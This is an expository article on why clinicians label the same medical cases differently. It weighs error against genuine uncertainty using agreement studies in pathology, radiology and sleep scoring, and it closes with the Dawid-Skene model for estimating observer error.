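# Disagreement between clinicians in diagnostic labels: uncertainty or error?

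## What a diagnostic label records

A diagnostic label is the name of a disease, or a note of its absence, that someone has attached to the record of a case, such as a photograph of a mole, a chest X-ray or a bone marrow smear. Developers of medical artificial intelligence collect thousands of these labels to train classifiers, programs that sort new cases into diagnoses. Clinicians supply many of the labels, and competent clinicians often label the same case differently. Some researchers regard the minority labels as mistakes and try to correct them. Others hold that the disagreement itself carries information about the case, the evidence or the definition of the disease.

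An observer is a clinician who assigns a diagnostic label to a case. Observers are also called readers, raters, graders or annotators in the literature. A split vote is a case that observers, judging independently, labeled differently. A label's vote share is the fraction of observers who chose it.

### How a classifier learns from labels

A classifier takes in a case, often as an image, and outputs a probability for each diagnosis on a fixed list. For a photograph of a mole, it might output 0.7 for melanoma and 0.3 for a benign mole. These probabilities depend on the classifier's parameters, a large set of adjustable values. *Correlations of Cross-Entropy Loss in Machine Learning* describes training as repeatedly adjusting the parameters to reduce a loss function, which measures the discrepancy between the output and a target. The target is the label, and training doesn't check it against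 the patient's condition, so a wrong label influences the parameters as much as a right one.

The usual loss for this purpose is cross-entropy:

L = −(y₁ log p₁ + y₂ log p₂ + …)

Here p₁ is the probability that the classifier gives to the first diagnosis, and y₁ is the weight that the label gives to it. The weights can be any non-negative numbers that add up to one, but *Exploring internal representations of self-supervised networks* notes that they are typically a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. A label of that form is called a hard label and names only one diagnosis. A soft label gives a probability to each diagnosis, and developers often take these from the vote share.

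Suppose five observers look at one mole, and three call it melanoma while two call it benign. The majority label, the hard label that follows the most common answer, is melanoma. Against that target an output of 0.6 for melanoma has a loss of 0.51 and an output of 0.99 has a loss of 0.01, so training favours near-certainty. Against the soft label of 0.6 and 0.4, an output of 0.6 has a loss of 0.67, the lowest possible, and an output of 0.99 has a loss of 1.85. The same five opinions therefore push the classifier towards different answers, depending on how the developer writes them down. (A real classifier fits many cases at once, so its output for this mole also depends on the labels of moles that look like it.)

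Calibration is the match between a stated probability and how often the predicted event occurs. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) gives the standard example of a well-calibrated classifier, which is correct in about 70% of the cases to which it assigns 70% confidence. Whether an answer counts as correct depends on where the labels came from.

### Where labels come from

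Developers can choose among several sources for diagnostic labels. *Deep learning workflow in radiology*, a primer for radiologists, lists histopathology (the examination of tissue under a microscope), follow-up examinations, a different kind of scan and later clinical outcomes. It also lists human readers, who may be novices or experts, working alone or in groups.

Having experts read every image in a very large collection costs too much. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes how the makers of CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, two widely used sets of chest X-rays, ran rule-based software over the radiologists' written reports. The CheXpert program looks for 14 common findings. Each label therefore depends on both the radiologist's reading of the image and the program's reading of the report. If the program misreads a sentence, the wrong label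 is a collection defect, an error that arises from how people gathered the data. Clerical slips and swapped images are also collection defects. CheXpert has a separate value for findings the radiologist was unsure about, while ChestX-ray14, another large set, often reduces them to yes or no.

When tissue is hard to get, a label can be based on follow-up. Doctors rarely biopsy a suspected choroidal melanoma, a cancer at the back of the eye. One study covered by the review *Artificial Intelligence in the Detection and Risk Stratification of Choroidal Melanoma* counted a lesion as transformed if it grew by more than 0.5 mm within 24 months. Some datasets combine labels from different sources. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* used biopsy results for lesions that had been biopsied, mostly those that already looked suspicious, and senior physicians'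 review of the imaging for the rest.

Many labels have no check beyond another clinician's opinion. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) audited 44 studies of programs that look for inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root. In 33 of them, the label was an expert's reading of the same image the program received. Only eight used something independent of the image, and two of those used the result of treatment years later, which tests a forecast rather than the detection of disease. *Artificial Intelligence Approaches for Gastrointestinal Bleeding Detection in Capsule Endoscopy* (Helal, Regala and Rahman, 2026) reviewed 15 studies of programs that look for bleeding in images from swallowed cameras, and found none that compared the program with conventional endoscopy or clinical outcomes. Definitive standards are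 more common in cancer imaging. Half of the 186 studies in *Systematic review of research design and reporting of imaging studies* used one, usually histopathology.

A study's reference standard is the procedure whose result it accepts as the correct diagnosis. The EQUATOR Network, in *The STARD reporting guideline for writing diagnostic accuracy study articles*, defines it as the best available method for establishing whether a patient has the condition, and reserves "gold standard" for a method free of error. Machine-learning papers often use the term "ground truth" instead. Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024), in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, advise against both terms, because "ground truth" suggests that somebody knows the absolute truth when the label may be uncertain. They also ask authors to report the number and qualifications of the people who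 annotated the data, and how the authors measured and resolved variation between them. In the dental audit, only 17 of the 44 studies gave a figure for agreement on their own labels.

The best available method may itself be in dispute. Endometriosis is a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere. Surgeons long confirmed it by looking inside the abdomen and sending samples to a pathologist. Deslandes, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The problem with the 'truth'*, point out that deep lesions can lie hidden under scar tissue, that some surgeons burn lesions away and leave nothing to examine, and that some typical lesions don't meet the microscopic criteria. Recent European and Australasian guidelines no longer name surgery as the gold standard, and no other method has clearly replaced it.

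### What becomes of a split vote

Most datasets hold one label per case, so their creators have to resolve disagreements between observers. The simplest way is to take the majority label. Another is adjudication, in which observers who disagree discuss the case and settle on one label. In the breast ultrasound study, two senior physicians independently sorted faulty reports by type of error, discussed their differences, and referred any they couldn't resolve to a third.

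Some researchers exclude cases on which clinicians disagree. *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* compared each reader with the agreed verdict of two others. When those two disagreed, it excluded the case on the ground that no valid reference label existed. This simplifies the calculation but removes from the test the cases that clinicians found hardest to agree on. Other researchers keep the cases but don't record the disagreement. In *Diagnostic Performance of ChatGPT-4o in Analyzing Oral Mucosal Lesions*, five specialists discussed 110 images together until they were unanimous, and the researchers kept no individual ratings, so nobody can now tell which diagnoses were obvious and which were disputed.

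### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of cases to which two observers give the same label. The following table uses hypothetical figures for 100 cases, taken from *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014).

| | Observer B: disease | Observer B: no disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Observer A: disease** | 40 | 9 | 49 |
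| **Observer A: no disease** | 6 | 45 | 51 |
| **Total** | 46 | 54 | 100 |

The observers agree on 40 + 45 = 85 cases, or 85%. Some of that agreement would occur even if they ignored the images. Observer A diagnoses disease in 49% of cases and observer B in 46%. If their answers had no connection, both would say "disease" in 0.49 × 0.46 = 0.225 of cases and both would say "no disease" in 0.51 × 0.54 = 0.275, which makes 0.50 in all. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With Pₒ for the observed agreement and Pₑ for the agreement expected by chance,

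κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ) = (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

Kappa can fall when a disease is rare, even if the observers agree just as often. In another of Shankar and Bangdiwala's tables, with the less common category taken as disease, both observers find disease in 5 cases and neither finds it in 80. Observer A alone finds it in 5, and observer B alone in 10. They still agree on 85% of cases, but two people who find no disease in nearly every case will agree most of the time by chance. Pₑ therefore rises to 0.10 × 0.15 + 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.78, and kappa falls to 0.07 / 0.22 = 0.32.

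Kappa can be close to zero even when raters agree on most cases. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials by whether the investigators had randomised individuals or whole communities. Nearly every trial fell under "individuals". Agreement was 84%, but kappa was 0.04. Statisticians have proposed alternatives that stay close to the raw agreement, such as Gwet's AC1 and Bangdiwala's B, which come to 0.81 and 0.82 for the rare-disease table. These higher figures do not clearly describe the situation better, since at least one observer suspected disease in 20 of those 100 cases and both did so in only 5. A reader who wants to know how reliable the positive diagnoses are needs the whole table, and a low kappa for a rare condition cannot be compared directly with a high one for a common condition.

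### Two readings of a split vote

On one reading, every case has a single true label before anyone looks, so when observers disagree, at least one is wrong. Misclassification noise is the difference between the recorded label and the true one. *Deep learning with noisy labels in medical prediction problems* (2024), a review of the medical literature, treats variation between observers as a sign of label noise and discusses it alongside fatigue, distraction, uneven expertise and data-entry errors. The remedy on this view is to get closer to the true label by asking better observers, adjudicating, taking a biopsy or using software that flags suspect labels. Plenty of cases fit this description. For example, a fracture that a tired radiologist overlooks is still there, even if every colleague overlooks it too.

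On the other reading, observers can disagree without any of them making a mistake because there is genuine uncertainty, meaning that the case does not settle the matter. The evidence may be too thin, as when two moles look alike in a photograph but differ under the microscope, or the definition of the disease may not say where a borderline case belongs. Deslandes and colleagues suggest that when three radiologists interpret an ultrasound sign differently, the label could give the distribution of their opinions instead of a forced consensus. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) goes further and argues that under genuine uncertainty the spread of answers is the correct target for training, rather than an approximation of it.

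Disagreement can reflect uncertainty in some cases and error in others, even within the same dataset. In *Position*, a paper on how people construct reference data, Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) accept that inattention and poor expertise cause some of the variation between annotators, but deny that mistakes explain all of it. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) assumes for its own purposes that each image has one correct hard label, but grants that variation between annotators often reflects inherent uncertainty and poses a separate problem.

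### Three things a label might stand for

Whether a minority answer is wrong depends on what the label is meant to record. It might record what a competent observer would say about the image, in which case other observers are the proper authority and the vote share of a large panel is the correct answer. This is a respectable target. Alkhattab and Bokhary accept an expert's reading as an adequate reference when a program claims only to find dark areas on a dental X-ray, but they object when its makers describe the same result as detecting disease.

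A label might instead stand for **what a reference standard would show**, which can differ greatly from what clinicians see on an X-ray. When investigators compared dental images of human cadavers with the tissue itself, a single digital X-ray revealed 27% of the diseased sites and a three-dimensional scan revealed 89%. One commercial family of programs detected 92.3% of lesions when the reference answers came from two readers of the same X-rays, and 47.9% when they came from specialists reading three-dimensional scans. The two evaluations also differed in size, design and patients, so the choice of reference may not explain the whole gap. Still, observers who all miss a lesion agree perfectly, so neither their kappa nor their vote share can reveal the error.

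Or a label might stand for **whether the case falls under a category with no sharp boundary**. Gitau's example is the plasma cell, a white blood cell that pathologists count in bone marrow to diagnose multiple myeloma. The World Health Organization's criteria require that at least 10% of the cells be plasma cells of a single clone. The cells range continuously from normal to highly abnormal, and experienced haematologists draw the line in slightly different places. A biopsy cannot settle the question because they are already looking at one. A committee could set a sharper rule, but it would be deciding where to draw the line, not discovering a fact about the cell.

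These targets can require different probabilities for the same case. Suppose 60% of dermatologists would call a mole melanoma, while pathologists find cancer in 30% of moles that look like it. An output of 0.6 is then well calibrated as a forecast of dermatologists' opinions but too high as a forecast of the pathology report.

### The thesis

The careful version of the thesis is that a split vote often reflects genuine uncertainty when competent observers judge a case independently, on the same evidence, and no flaw in how the labels were collected explains the difference. In those cases, the vote share carries information about the case that a majority label discards. Developers should therefore not count minority answers as errors without some further reason. This thesis is weaker than the position of *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, because it allows that some split votes come from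 mistakes and does not equate the vote share with the probability of disease.

Several findings would count against the view that split votes reflect uncertainty. If most splits disappeared when the same observers reexamined the same evidence, carelessness would explain them better. If a few weak observers cast most of the minority votes, the splits would reflect those observers rather than the cases. If biopsies confirmed 95% of three-to-two majorities, the images must have contained enough evidence to settle most of those cases, and the dissenters missed it. And if a fresh panel's vote shares were unrelated to the first panel's, or if classifiers trained on vote shares did no better on new patients than classifiers trained on majority labels, the vote shares would not be worth keeping in a diagnostic label, whatever caused the disagreement.

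## How often clinicians disagree, and what a second look, discussion or more information changes

Clinicians agree almost perfectly on some diagnostic questions and only a little better than chance on others. Researchers have tested whether disagreement lasts by showing the same observer the same case twice, letting observers discuss a label, and giving them better scans.

### Rates of agreement

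In one of the largest studies of breast pathology, Joann Elmore and colleagues (2015) compared the readings of 115 pathologists with those of three experts, using 240 biopsies. The pathologists chose among four diagnoses: benign tissue, atypia (abnormal cells that fall short of cancer), ductal carcinoma in situ or DCIS (cancer cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts), and invasive cancer. Overall agreement was 75.3% (95% confidence interval 73.4% to 77.0%), according to the evidence review *Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label?*. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, report 48% agreement for atypia. The pathologists called 17.1% of the atypia cases DCIS, but only 2.2% of the benign cases. The overall rate depends on the mix of cases, so the same pathologists would have agreed more often on a set with less atypia.

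Agreement is much higher on whether there is a tumor at all. In *Towards a New Standard*, a study of tissue from breast cancer operations, two pathologists agreed on this in 97.3% of 146 paired readings (kappa 0.94). Their kappa was only 0.36 for whether an image contained artefacts. Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, name detecting bone fractures as another task with relatively little disagreement.

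Pathologists agree less about early melanomas than about more advanced ones. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma* (2025), eight expert pathologists reviewed 792 suspicious skin lesions from eight German hospitals. Their kappa was 0.70 overall and 0.73 for invasive melanoma, but 0.43 for melanoma that had not yet grown below the outermost layer of the skin. The panel reached no majority on 33% of the thinnest invasive melanomas, but on less than 3.5% of the thicker ones.

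Sanz-Motilva, Martorell and colleagues (2025), in *Interobserver Variability in the Histopathological Evaluation of Melanoma*, measured how well pathologists agreed on individual microscopic features of the tumor in 60 melanoma cases from three Spanish hospitals. The average kappa was about 0.5. The researchers note that pathologists usually agree on a tumor's thickness and often disagree on regression, its partial disappearance. They concluded that some features, such as the presence of dead tissue, need new definitions or should be left out of future studies. Machine-learning researchers sometimes cite the average as evidence that pathologists agree only moderately on the diagnosis, as Lionetti and colleagues do, but the study did not measure how often pathologists disagree about whether a patient has melanoma.

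Psychiatric diagnosis depends mostly on what patients say. In the field trials for DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, two clinicians interviewed each patient separately. Borgohain and Mariathas report that the trials covered 23 diagnoses, with kappas ranging from very good (0.60 to 0.79) to below 0.20. The kappa for major depression was 0.28, even though the clinicians worked from written criteria. Patients may describe their symptoms differently in two interviews, so the clinicians did not always have the same evidence.

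Kappa is about as low for acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a sudden failure of the lungs that doctors diagnose partly from shadows on both sides of a chest X-ray. In *Improvement of an interobserver agreement of ARDS diagnosis by adding additional imaging* (2022), three experts read X-rays of ventilated patients at two Dutch hospitals. Their kappa was 0.24 on whether the shadows were consistent with ARDS.

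### The same observer looks again

Observers sometimes change their own answer on a second viewing, so lasting differences between observers can't be the only cause of split votes. In 2017 Sara Jackson and colleagues gave pathologists breast biopsies that the pathologists had already diagnosed. According to *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*, a later study of a new imaging method, they repeated their own diagnosis in 92% of invasive cancers, 84% of DCIS cases and 53% of atypia cases (confidence interval 47% to 59%). *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) cites a tuberculosis study in which radiologists disagreed with colleagues 25% of the time and with themselves 20% of the time.

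The same split of votes can arise whether observers hold firm opinions or waver. If 60% of pathologists always call a biopsy atypia and 40% always call it DCIS, two chosen at random will agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, and each will agree with themselves 100% of the time. If instead every pathologist wavers, calling the biopsy atypia on 60% of viewings and DCIS on the rest, two pathologists will still agree 52% of the time, but each will also agree with themselves only 52% of the time. The tuberculosis figures look much more like wavering than firm opinions, because two radiologists disagreed with each other only five percentage points more often than one radiologist disagreed with themselves.

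Pathologists repeated 92% of their invasive diagnoses but only 53% of their atypia diagnoses. Fatigue or carelessness could also make them contradict themselves, but carelessness alone doesn't easily explain this gap. The gap is easier to explain if atypia biopsies often lie near a diagnostic boundary, where a slight change in what the pathologist notices or emphasizes can change the diagnosis. Atypia also lies between two other diagnoses, so a pathologist can change it to either a milder or a more serious one.

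These figures measure pathologists' agreement with their own first readings. They don't show that the second reading was better, or whether pathologists who had disagreed with each other moved closer together. We would need evidence of that convergence to conclude that a careful second look removes split votes.

### What discussion settles

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina from diabetes. Earlier studies of its grading found kappas between 0.40 and 0.65. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards for evaluating machine learning* (2017), Krause, Gulshan and colleagues asked three retina specialists to grade photographs of the back of the eye on a five-step scale, from no disease to the most severe form. The specialists first graded alone, then discussed every photograph on which they had disagreed until all three accepted one grade.

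By this adjudicated grade, 210 of the 1,813 gradable photographs showed at least moderate disease. The specialists' majority label had missed 25 of these (11.9%), including 22 in which the majority had seen no disease. Discussion changed the majority label on 113 photographs, raising the grade of 97 and lowering the grade of 16.

Most of these changes probably happened because one specialist spotted a small lesion that the others overlooked until a colleague pointed it out. If so, the minority vote was right and the majority label was an error. Had the specialists simply been undecided, the changes should have run more evenly in both directions. This explanation is uncertain, because a panel may also become more cautious when missing a disease could lead to loss of sight, and the investigators did not check the adjudicated grades against another kind of eye scan.

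Other disagreements came from the written scale, which did not make clear, for example, whether a photograph with numerous hemorrhages was more likely to represent moderate or severe disease. After the three specialists agreed on more precise definitions, many of their initial disagreements disappeared. Like a more precise rule for plasma cells, these definitions set a boundary but added no information about the patients. The specialists said afterwards that they had graded more precisely than clinicians normally do.

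Raghu and colleagues print two retinal photographs that show how far a vote share can depart from an adjudicated grade. Every doctor gave the first photograph the lowest grade, which means no retinopathy, but the doctors' grades for the second spread widely across the scale. After discussion, both photographs received the lowest grade. If that grade is right, anyone who had read the vote share as a probability of disease would have overestimated the second patient's risk. The spread correctly marked the second photograph as hard to grade, and Raghu and colleagues trained programs to predict such spreads from the image. They chose this pair as an illustration, so we cannot use it to estimate how often doctors disagree about a healthy eye.

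More disagreement remained after discussion in a study of sleep scoring. In *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019) recruited 36 sleep technologists and divided them into twelve panels of three. Each panel scored one patient's overnight recording of brain waves, eye movements and other signals. The technologists classified every 30-second segment as waking, rapid eye movement (REM) sleep or one of three other sleep stages. Panel members disagreed on 4,543 of 10,349 segments (44%).

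The panel members then took turns reviewing the disputed segments. They worked under pseudonyms because in earlier trials the most dominant or most respected experts had swayed the others. Each had to cite a rule from the scoring guideline for every decision and could read their colleagues' reasons. After one turn each, 1,667 segments were still in dispute, which is 37% of the original split votes and 16% of all segments. One participant wrote that they sometimes still disagreed and other times changed their perspective.

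Schaekermann and colleagues looked for features that predicted which disputes would last:

- Panels whose members had different amounts of experience disagreed more at the start and settled fewer of their disputes.
- Segments with complex brain waves caused more disagreement at the start, but panels resolved these disputes more easily than others.
- Segments in which the dominant rhythm kept changing caused no extra disagreement at the start, but the disputes that did arise were harder to resolve. Such a segment may contain evidence for more than one stage.
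- The strongest predictor was disagreement over whether a particular pattern appeared in the recording at all, especially the slow waves that are typical of deep sleep.

Discussion was limited to three rounds, so more of it might have settled some of the remaining disputes. Some technologists may also have given way without changing their minds, and there is no independent test of sleep stage that could show whether they were persuaded or simply conformed. The discussions did change the proportion of sleep scored as REM, a result that doctors use. It fell overall, with changes ranging from −7.5% to +1.4%.

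Some investigators let a third expert decide instead of holding a discussion. Aubreville, Wilm and colleagues (2023), in *A comprehensive multi-domain dataset for mitotic figure detection*, collected images of dividing tumor cells, which pathologists count to judge how aggressive a cancer is. Two pathologists disagreed on about 20% of the candidate cells, and a third chose the final label for those. The third pathologist's answers split almost evenly between "dividing" and "not dividing". With only one deciding vote per cell, we can't tell whether about half of the disputed cells really were dividing or the third pathologist found them as difficult as the first two did.

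### Better evidence and finer scales

The ARDS study tested whether experts would agree more if they had better images or could express doubt. The three experts reviewed the records of 401 patients. They first answered yes or no to whether an image showed the shadows typical of ARDS, then rated their confidence in the diagnosis on an eight-grade scale, from near-certainty that the patient did not have ARDS to near-certainty that the patient did.

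The investigators measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). This is the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between patients, rather than from differences between experts or unexplained inconsistency. As with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement.

| Evidence | ICC, yes or no | ICC, eight-grade scale |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, first day | 0.23 | 0.25 |
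| X-ray plus lung ultrasound, first day | not given | 0.49 |
| X-ray plus CT scan | 0.42 | 0.49 |

The extra images accounted for most of the improvement in agreement. CT raised the ICC by about 0.20 for yes-or-no answers, and the result was similar in an analysis of only the patients who had a CT scan. The finer scale added 0.02 on the first-day X-rays. Even that gain may have another cause, because the yes-or-no answers were about the shadows while the confidence ratings were about the disease.

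The experts' confidence in a reading was a good guide to whether they would keep it. When they were moderately or highly confident after an X-ray, they kept their judgment after seeing the CT scan in 297 of 334 readings (89%). When they were less confident, the CT scan raised their confidence to moderate or high in 82 of 131 readings (63%). We would expect this if the X-ray had often left the answer open. Two experts who disagree about an X-ray like this and later agree about the CT scan did not necessarily make a mistake the first time.

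However, the uncertainty remains for a classifier that receives only X-rays, even if a CT scan would resolve it. Whether uncertainty is genuine therefore depends on the evidence available. A split vote can accurately describe what an X-ray shows, even if further tests settle the patient's diagnosis later that day.

Even with better imaging, the experts were far from full agreement. Their scores left the diagnosis uncertain for 152 of the 401 patients. At a consensus meeting, they reviewed all the data again and decided that 73 of these patients probably had ARDS and 79 probably did not.

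Genetic tests have had a similar partial effect in skin pathology. *The impact of next generation sequencing on interobserver agreement and diagnostic accuracy* reports a survey in which 32 experienced dermatopathologists diagnosed 39 difficult growths from a family that includes benign moles and melanomas. Agreement on which were melanomas rose from 0.41 to 0.51 after the pathologists saw genetic sequencing results.

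### Dividing the variation into parts

Borgohain and Mariathas tried to measure how much of the variation comes from the physician and how much from the case. They used HealthBench, a collection of health conversations for testing language models. The physicians read an AI model's answer to a health question and marked whether it met a written criterion, but did not diagnose patients. The data contain 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one combination of a conversation, an answer and a criterion. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

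The statistical model treats each judgment as a sum:

judgment = overall average + physician effect + criterion effect + residual

A physician's general tendency to be strict or lenient (the physician effect) accounted for 2.4% of the variance, and how easy a criterion is to meet (the criterion effect) accounted for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was residual. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points, so a few unusually harsh or generous graders do not explain the split votes in HealthBench.

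Borgohain and Mariathas call the residual "case-level" and interpret it as noise in the sense used by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, who regard variability in professional judgment as a flaw. But the model has no separate term for the case, so the residual includes disagreement among the physicians as well as differences between answers they agreed were good and answers they agreed were bad.

Two physicians who judge the same case differ about 22% of the time. For yes-or-no judgments, the variance within a case is half that rate, or 0.11, out of a total variance of 0.18. By this rough calculation, disagreement about the same case makes up around 60% of the variance, including the physicians' 2.4%. That is still a large share, but well below 82%.

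In a separate process, physicians had agreed on whether some of the conversations in the dataset involved uncertainty, and of what kind. Borgohain and Mariathas also tested what makes physicians disagree by comparing these descriptions with the disagreement rate in 8,526 cases.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Disagreement | Odds of disagreement, relative to none |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
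| Medical ambiguity only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

Missing context or unclear wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while ambiguity in the medicine itself made no detectable difference. Split votes can still reflect genuine uncertainty, because missing context is a form of genuine uncertainty even when somebody could supply the missing information.

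The result for medical ambiguity may also be specific to the task. Two physicians can agree that an AI model was right to call a question unsettled, and still choose different diagnoses if they have to name one. Disagreement in HealthBench was lowest, at 19.2%, for the group of criteria about hedging.

The dataset has other limits as evidence about diagnosis. Exactly two physicians judged 94.1% of the cases, so nearly every split vote is one against one. A 50% vote share from two people is weak evidence of how a large panel would vote. No physician judged the same case twice, so the data can't be used to separate a physician's settled view from a passing one. The type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of it has no known cause.

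### Images that programs and experts both get wrong

Another way to test whether a case is itself difficult is to look for images that many different observers get wrong. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers of five designs on a public collection of dermatoscopic images (magnified photographs of skin lesions). All five designs misclassified the same 823 images. If their errors had been unrelated, the number would usually have been three or fewer.

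Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, then diagnosed 190 difficult images and 80 easy ones that every classifier had got right. Their agreement with the recorded labels had a kappa of 0.61 on the easy images and 0.08 on the difficult ones. Agreement among the dermatologists also fell, from a kappa of 0.46 on the easy images to 0.28 on the difficult ones.

The comparison with the recorded labels needs care because the selection method favors wrong labels. If someone had recorded a benign mole as melanoma, good classifiers and good dermatologists would call it benign, the study would count them as mistaken, and the image would join the difficult group. Cino and colleagues therefore tried to trace where the labels came from, but could do so for only 254 of the difficult images, all from one dataset. Tissue examination had confirmed 245 of those labels, so wrong labels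 are unlikely to be why most of those 254 images were classed as difficult, although pathologists also disagree about some melanomas.

How much the dermatologists agreed with each other does not depend on the recorded labels, so it is the more reliable sign that these images are hard to read. Blur or other quality problems made 18 of the 270 images hard for the dermatologists to diagnose, and such images were more common in the difficult group. Image quality explains only part of the difference, and Cino and colleagues leave open what explains the rest.

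A majority vote would not have corrected the errors on the difficult images. The dermatologists' majority diagnosis was wrong for every basal cell carcinoma in that group, although this is a common skin cancer and they had recognized most of the examples among the easy images.

### Sources of disagreement

These studies suggest five main sources of disagreement, and several can affect the same case. One of them, a lapse of attention, makes an answer wrong, but the other four can lead observers to disagree even when each has read the available evidence correctly. The list starts with causes in the evidence and the disease and ends with causes in the observer.

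1. Missing information. The evidence that would settle the diagnosis exists or could exist, but the observer doesn't have it. A CT scan supplied some of it for ARDS. Sometimes the information is in the file and observers have not displayed it. Schaekermann, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment*, give the example of retinal photographs in which new blood vessels become visible only when the viewer switches on a dark-red filter.

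2. A borderline position on a continuum. Atypical ductal hyperplasia, a form of atypia, lies between normal tissue and low-grade DCIS. *Atypical Ductal Hyperplasia at the Margin of Lumpectomy* describes one way to separate it from DCIS by size alone: the same kind of cells count as atypia if they fill fewer than two duct spaces or measure less than 2 mm in total. Borderline cases also tend to split observers in both directions. In *Assessment of a Diagnostic Classification System for Management of Lesions*, pathologists' diagnoses in the lowest class of skin lesions matched the majority 88.6% of the time. In the next class up, only 61 of 120 diagnoses matched it. Of the rest, 29 were more severe than the majority diagnosis and 30 were less severe.

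3. A vague definition. Observers can follow the same rule and still apply it differently. *Variability in grading of ductal carcinoma in situ among an international group* reports that nine pathologists from the Netherlands, Britain and the United States graded DCIS in 425 women with a kappa of 0.50. Allowing for their different national guidelines raised it only to 0.53, so most of the disagreement must have some other cause than the choice of guideline. Loose wording within the guidelines is one candidate, and personal thresholds are another.

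4. Different thresholds. Two observers may see the same abnormality but require different amounts of it before they name a disease. The eight pathologists in the German melanoma study all reviewed the same 792 lesions, yet the proportion that each diagnosed as non-invasive melanoma ranged from 4.7% to 18.6%. *Significant inter- and intra-laboratory variation in grading of ductal carcinoma in situ* found an even wider range in a single Dutch laboratory, where pathologists gave the middle grade to between 15.4% and 76.9% of their DCIS cases. That comparison is weaker, because the pathologists saw different patients and some graded as few as ten.

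5. Inattention and lack of skill. A retina specialist in the study by Krause and colleagues reviewed 193 photographs on which the majority label of three ophthalmologists differed from the adjudicated grade. The most common reason, in 36% of them, was a missed microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. Another 20% involved confusion between disease and an artefact, such as a speck of dust on the lens. Training matters too: *Interobserver variability in histopathologic diagnosis of melanocytic neoplasms* (2026) found that board certification in dermatopathology went with closer agreement.

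## Two statistical models of a split vote

Calculating anything from a split vote requires an assumption about how the votes arise. In the older statistical model, every case has one true class, and observers sometimes get it wrong. In the alternative, each case has some probability of receiving each label, and there need not be a correct one.

### The error model

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate how often individual clinicians make mistakes when nobody knows the correct answers. In their example, five anaesthetists used a standard form for each of 45 patients to rate the patient's fitness for surgery on a four-point scale. One anaesthetist rated every form three times, several weeks apart. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, later refitted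 their model to the same ratings.

The model starts from a hidden true class. Each patient belongs to one of the four classes, and a fraction πₖ of all patients belong to class k. Each observer then has a confusion matrix, a table of the probability of each label for each true class. Pullin and colleagues estimated this one for the anaesthetist who rated the forms three times:

| True class | Rated 1 | Rated 2 | Rated 3 | Rated 4 |
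|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| **2** | 0.06 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **3** | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.79 | 0.08 |
| **4** | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.69 |

The diagonal holds the correct ratings. This anaesthetist would rate a class 2 patient correctly 85% of the time, and most of the mistakes would be off by one class.

The model's last assumption is conditional independence. Once the true class is fixed, a mistake by one observer doesn't change the probability that another will make one. The probability of a whole set of ratings, given that class, is therefore the product of one entry from each observer's matrix.

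We could count each observer's mistakes if we knew the true classes, and we could work out the probable true classes if we knew how often each observer made each mistake. Since we know neither, the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm alternates between the two calculations. Let yᵢⱼ be the label that observer j gave to case i, θⱼ(k, l) the probability that observer j gives label l to a case of class k, and Tᵢ(k) the current estimate of the probability that case i belongs to class k.

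1. Start with a rough guess at each Tᵢ(k), such as the vote share.

2. Treat these guesses as if they were fractions of a patient, and use them to estimate the share of each class and each observer's confusion matrix. With N cases,

   πₖ = (1/N) Σᵢ Tᵢ(k)

   θⱼ(k, l) = [sum of Tᵢ(k) over the cases that observer j labeled l] / [sum of Tᵢ(k) over all cases]

3. Use the new estimates to revise the probability of each class for each case, by Bayes' theorem:

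   Tᵢ(k) = πₖ ∏ⱼ θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ) / Σₘ πₘ ∏ⱼ θⱼ(m, yᵢⱼ)

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Dawid and Skene describe the algorithm as a "slow but sure" way to find the values that make the observed ratings most probable.

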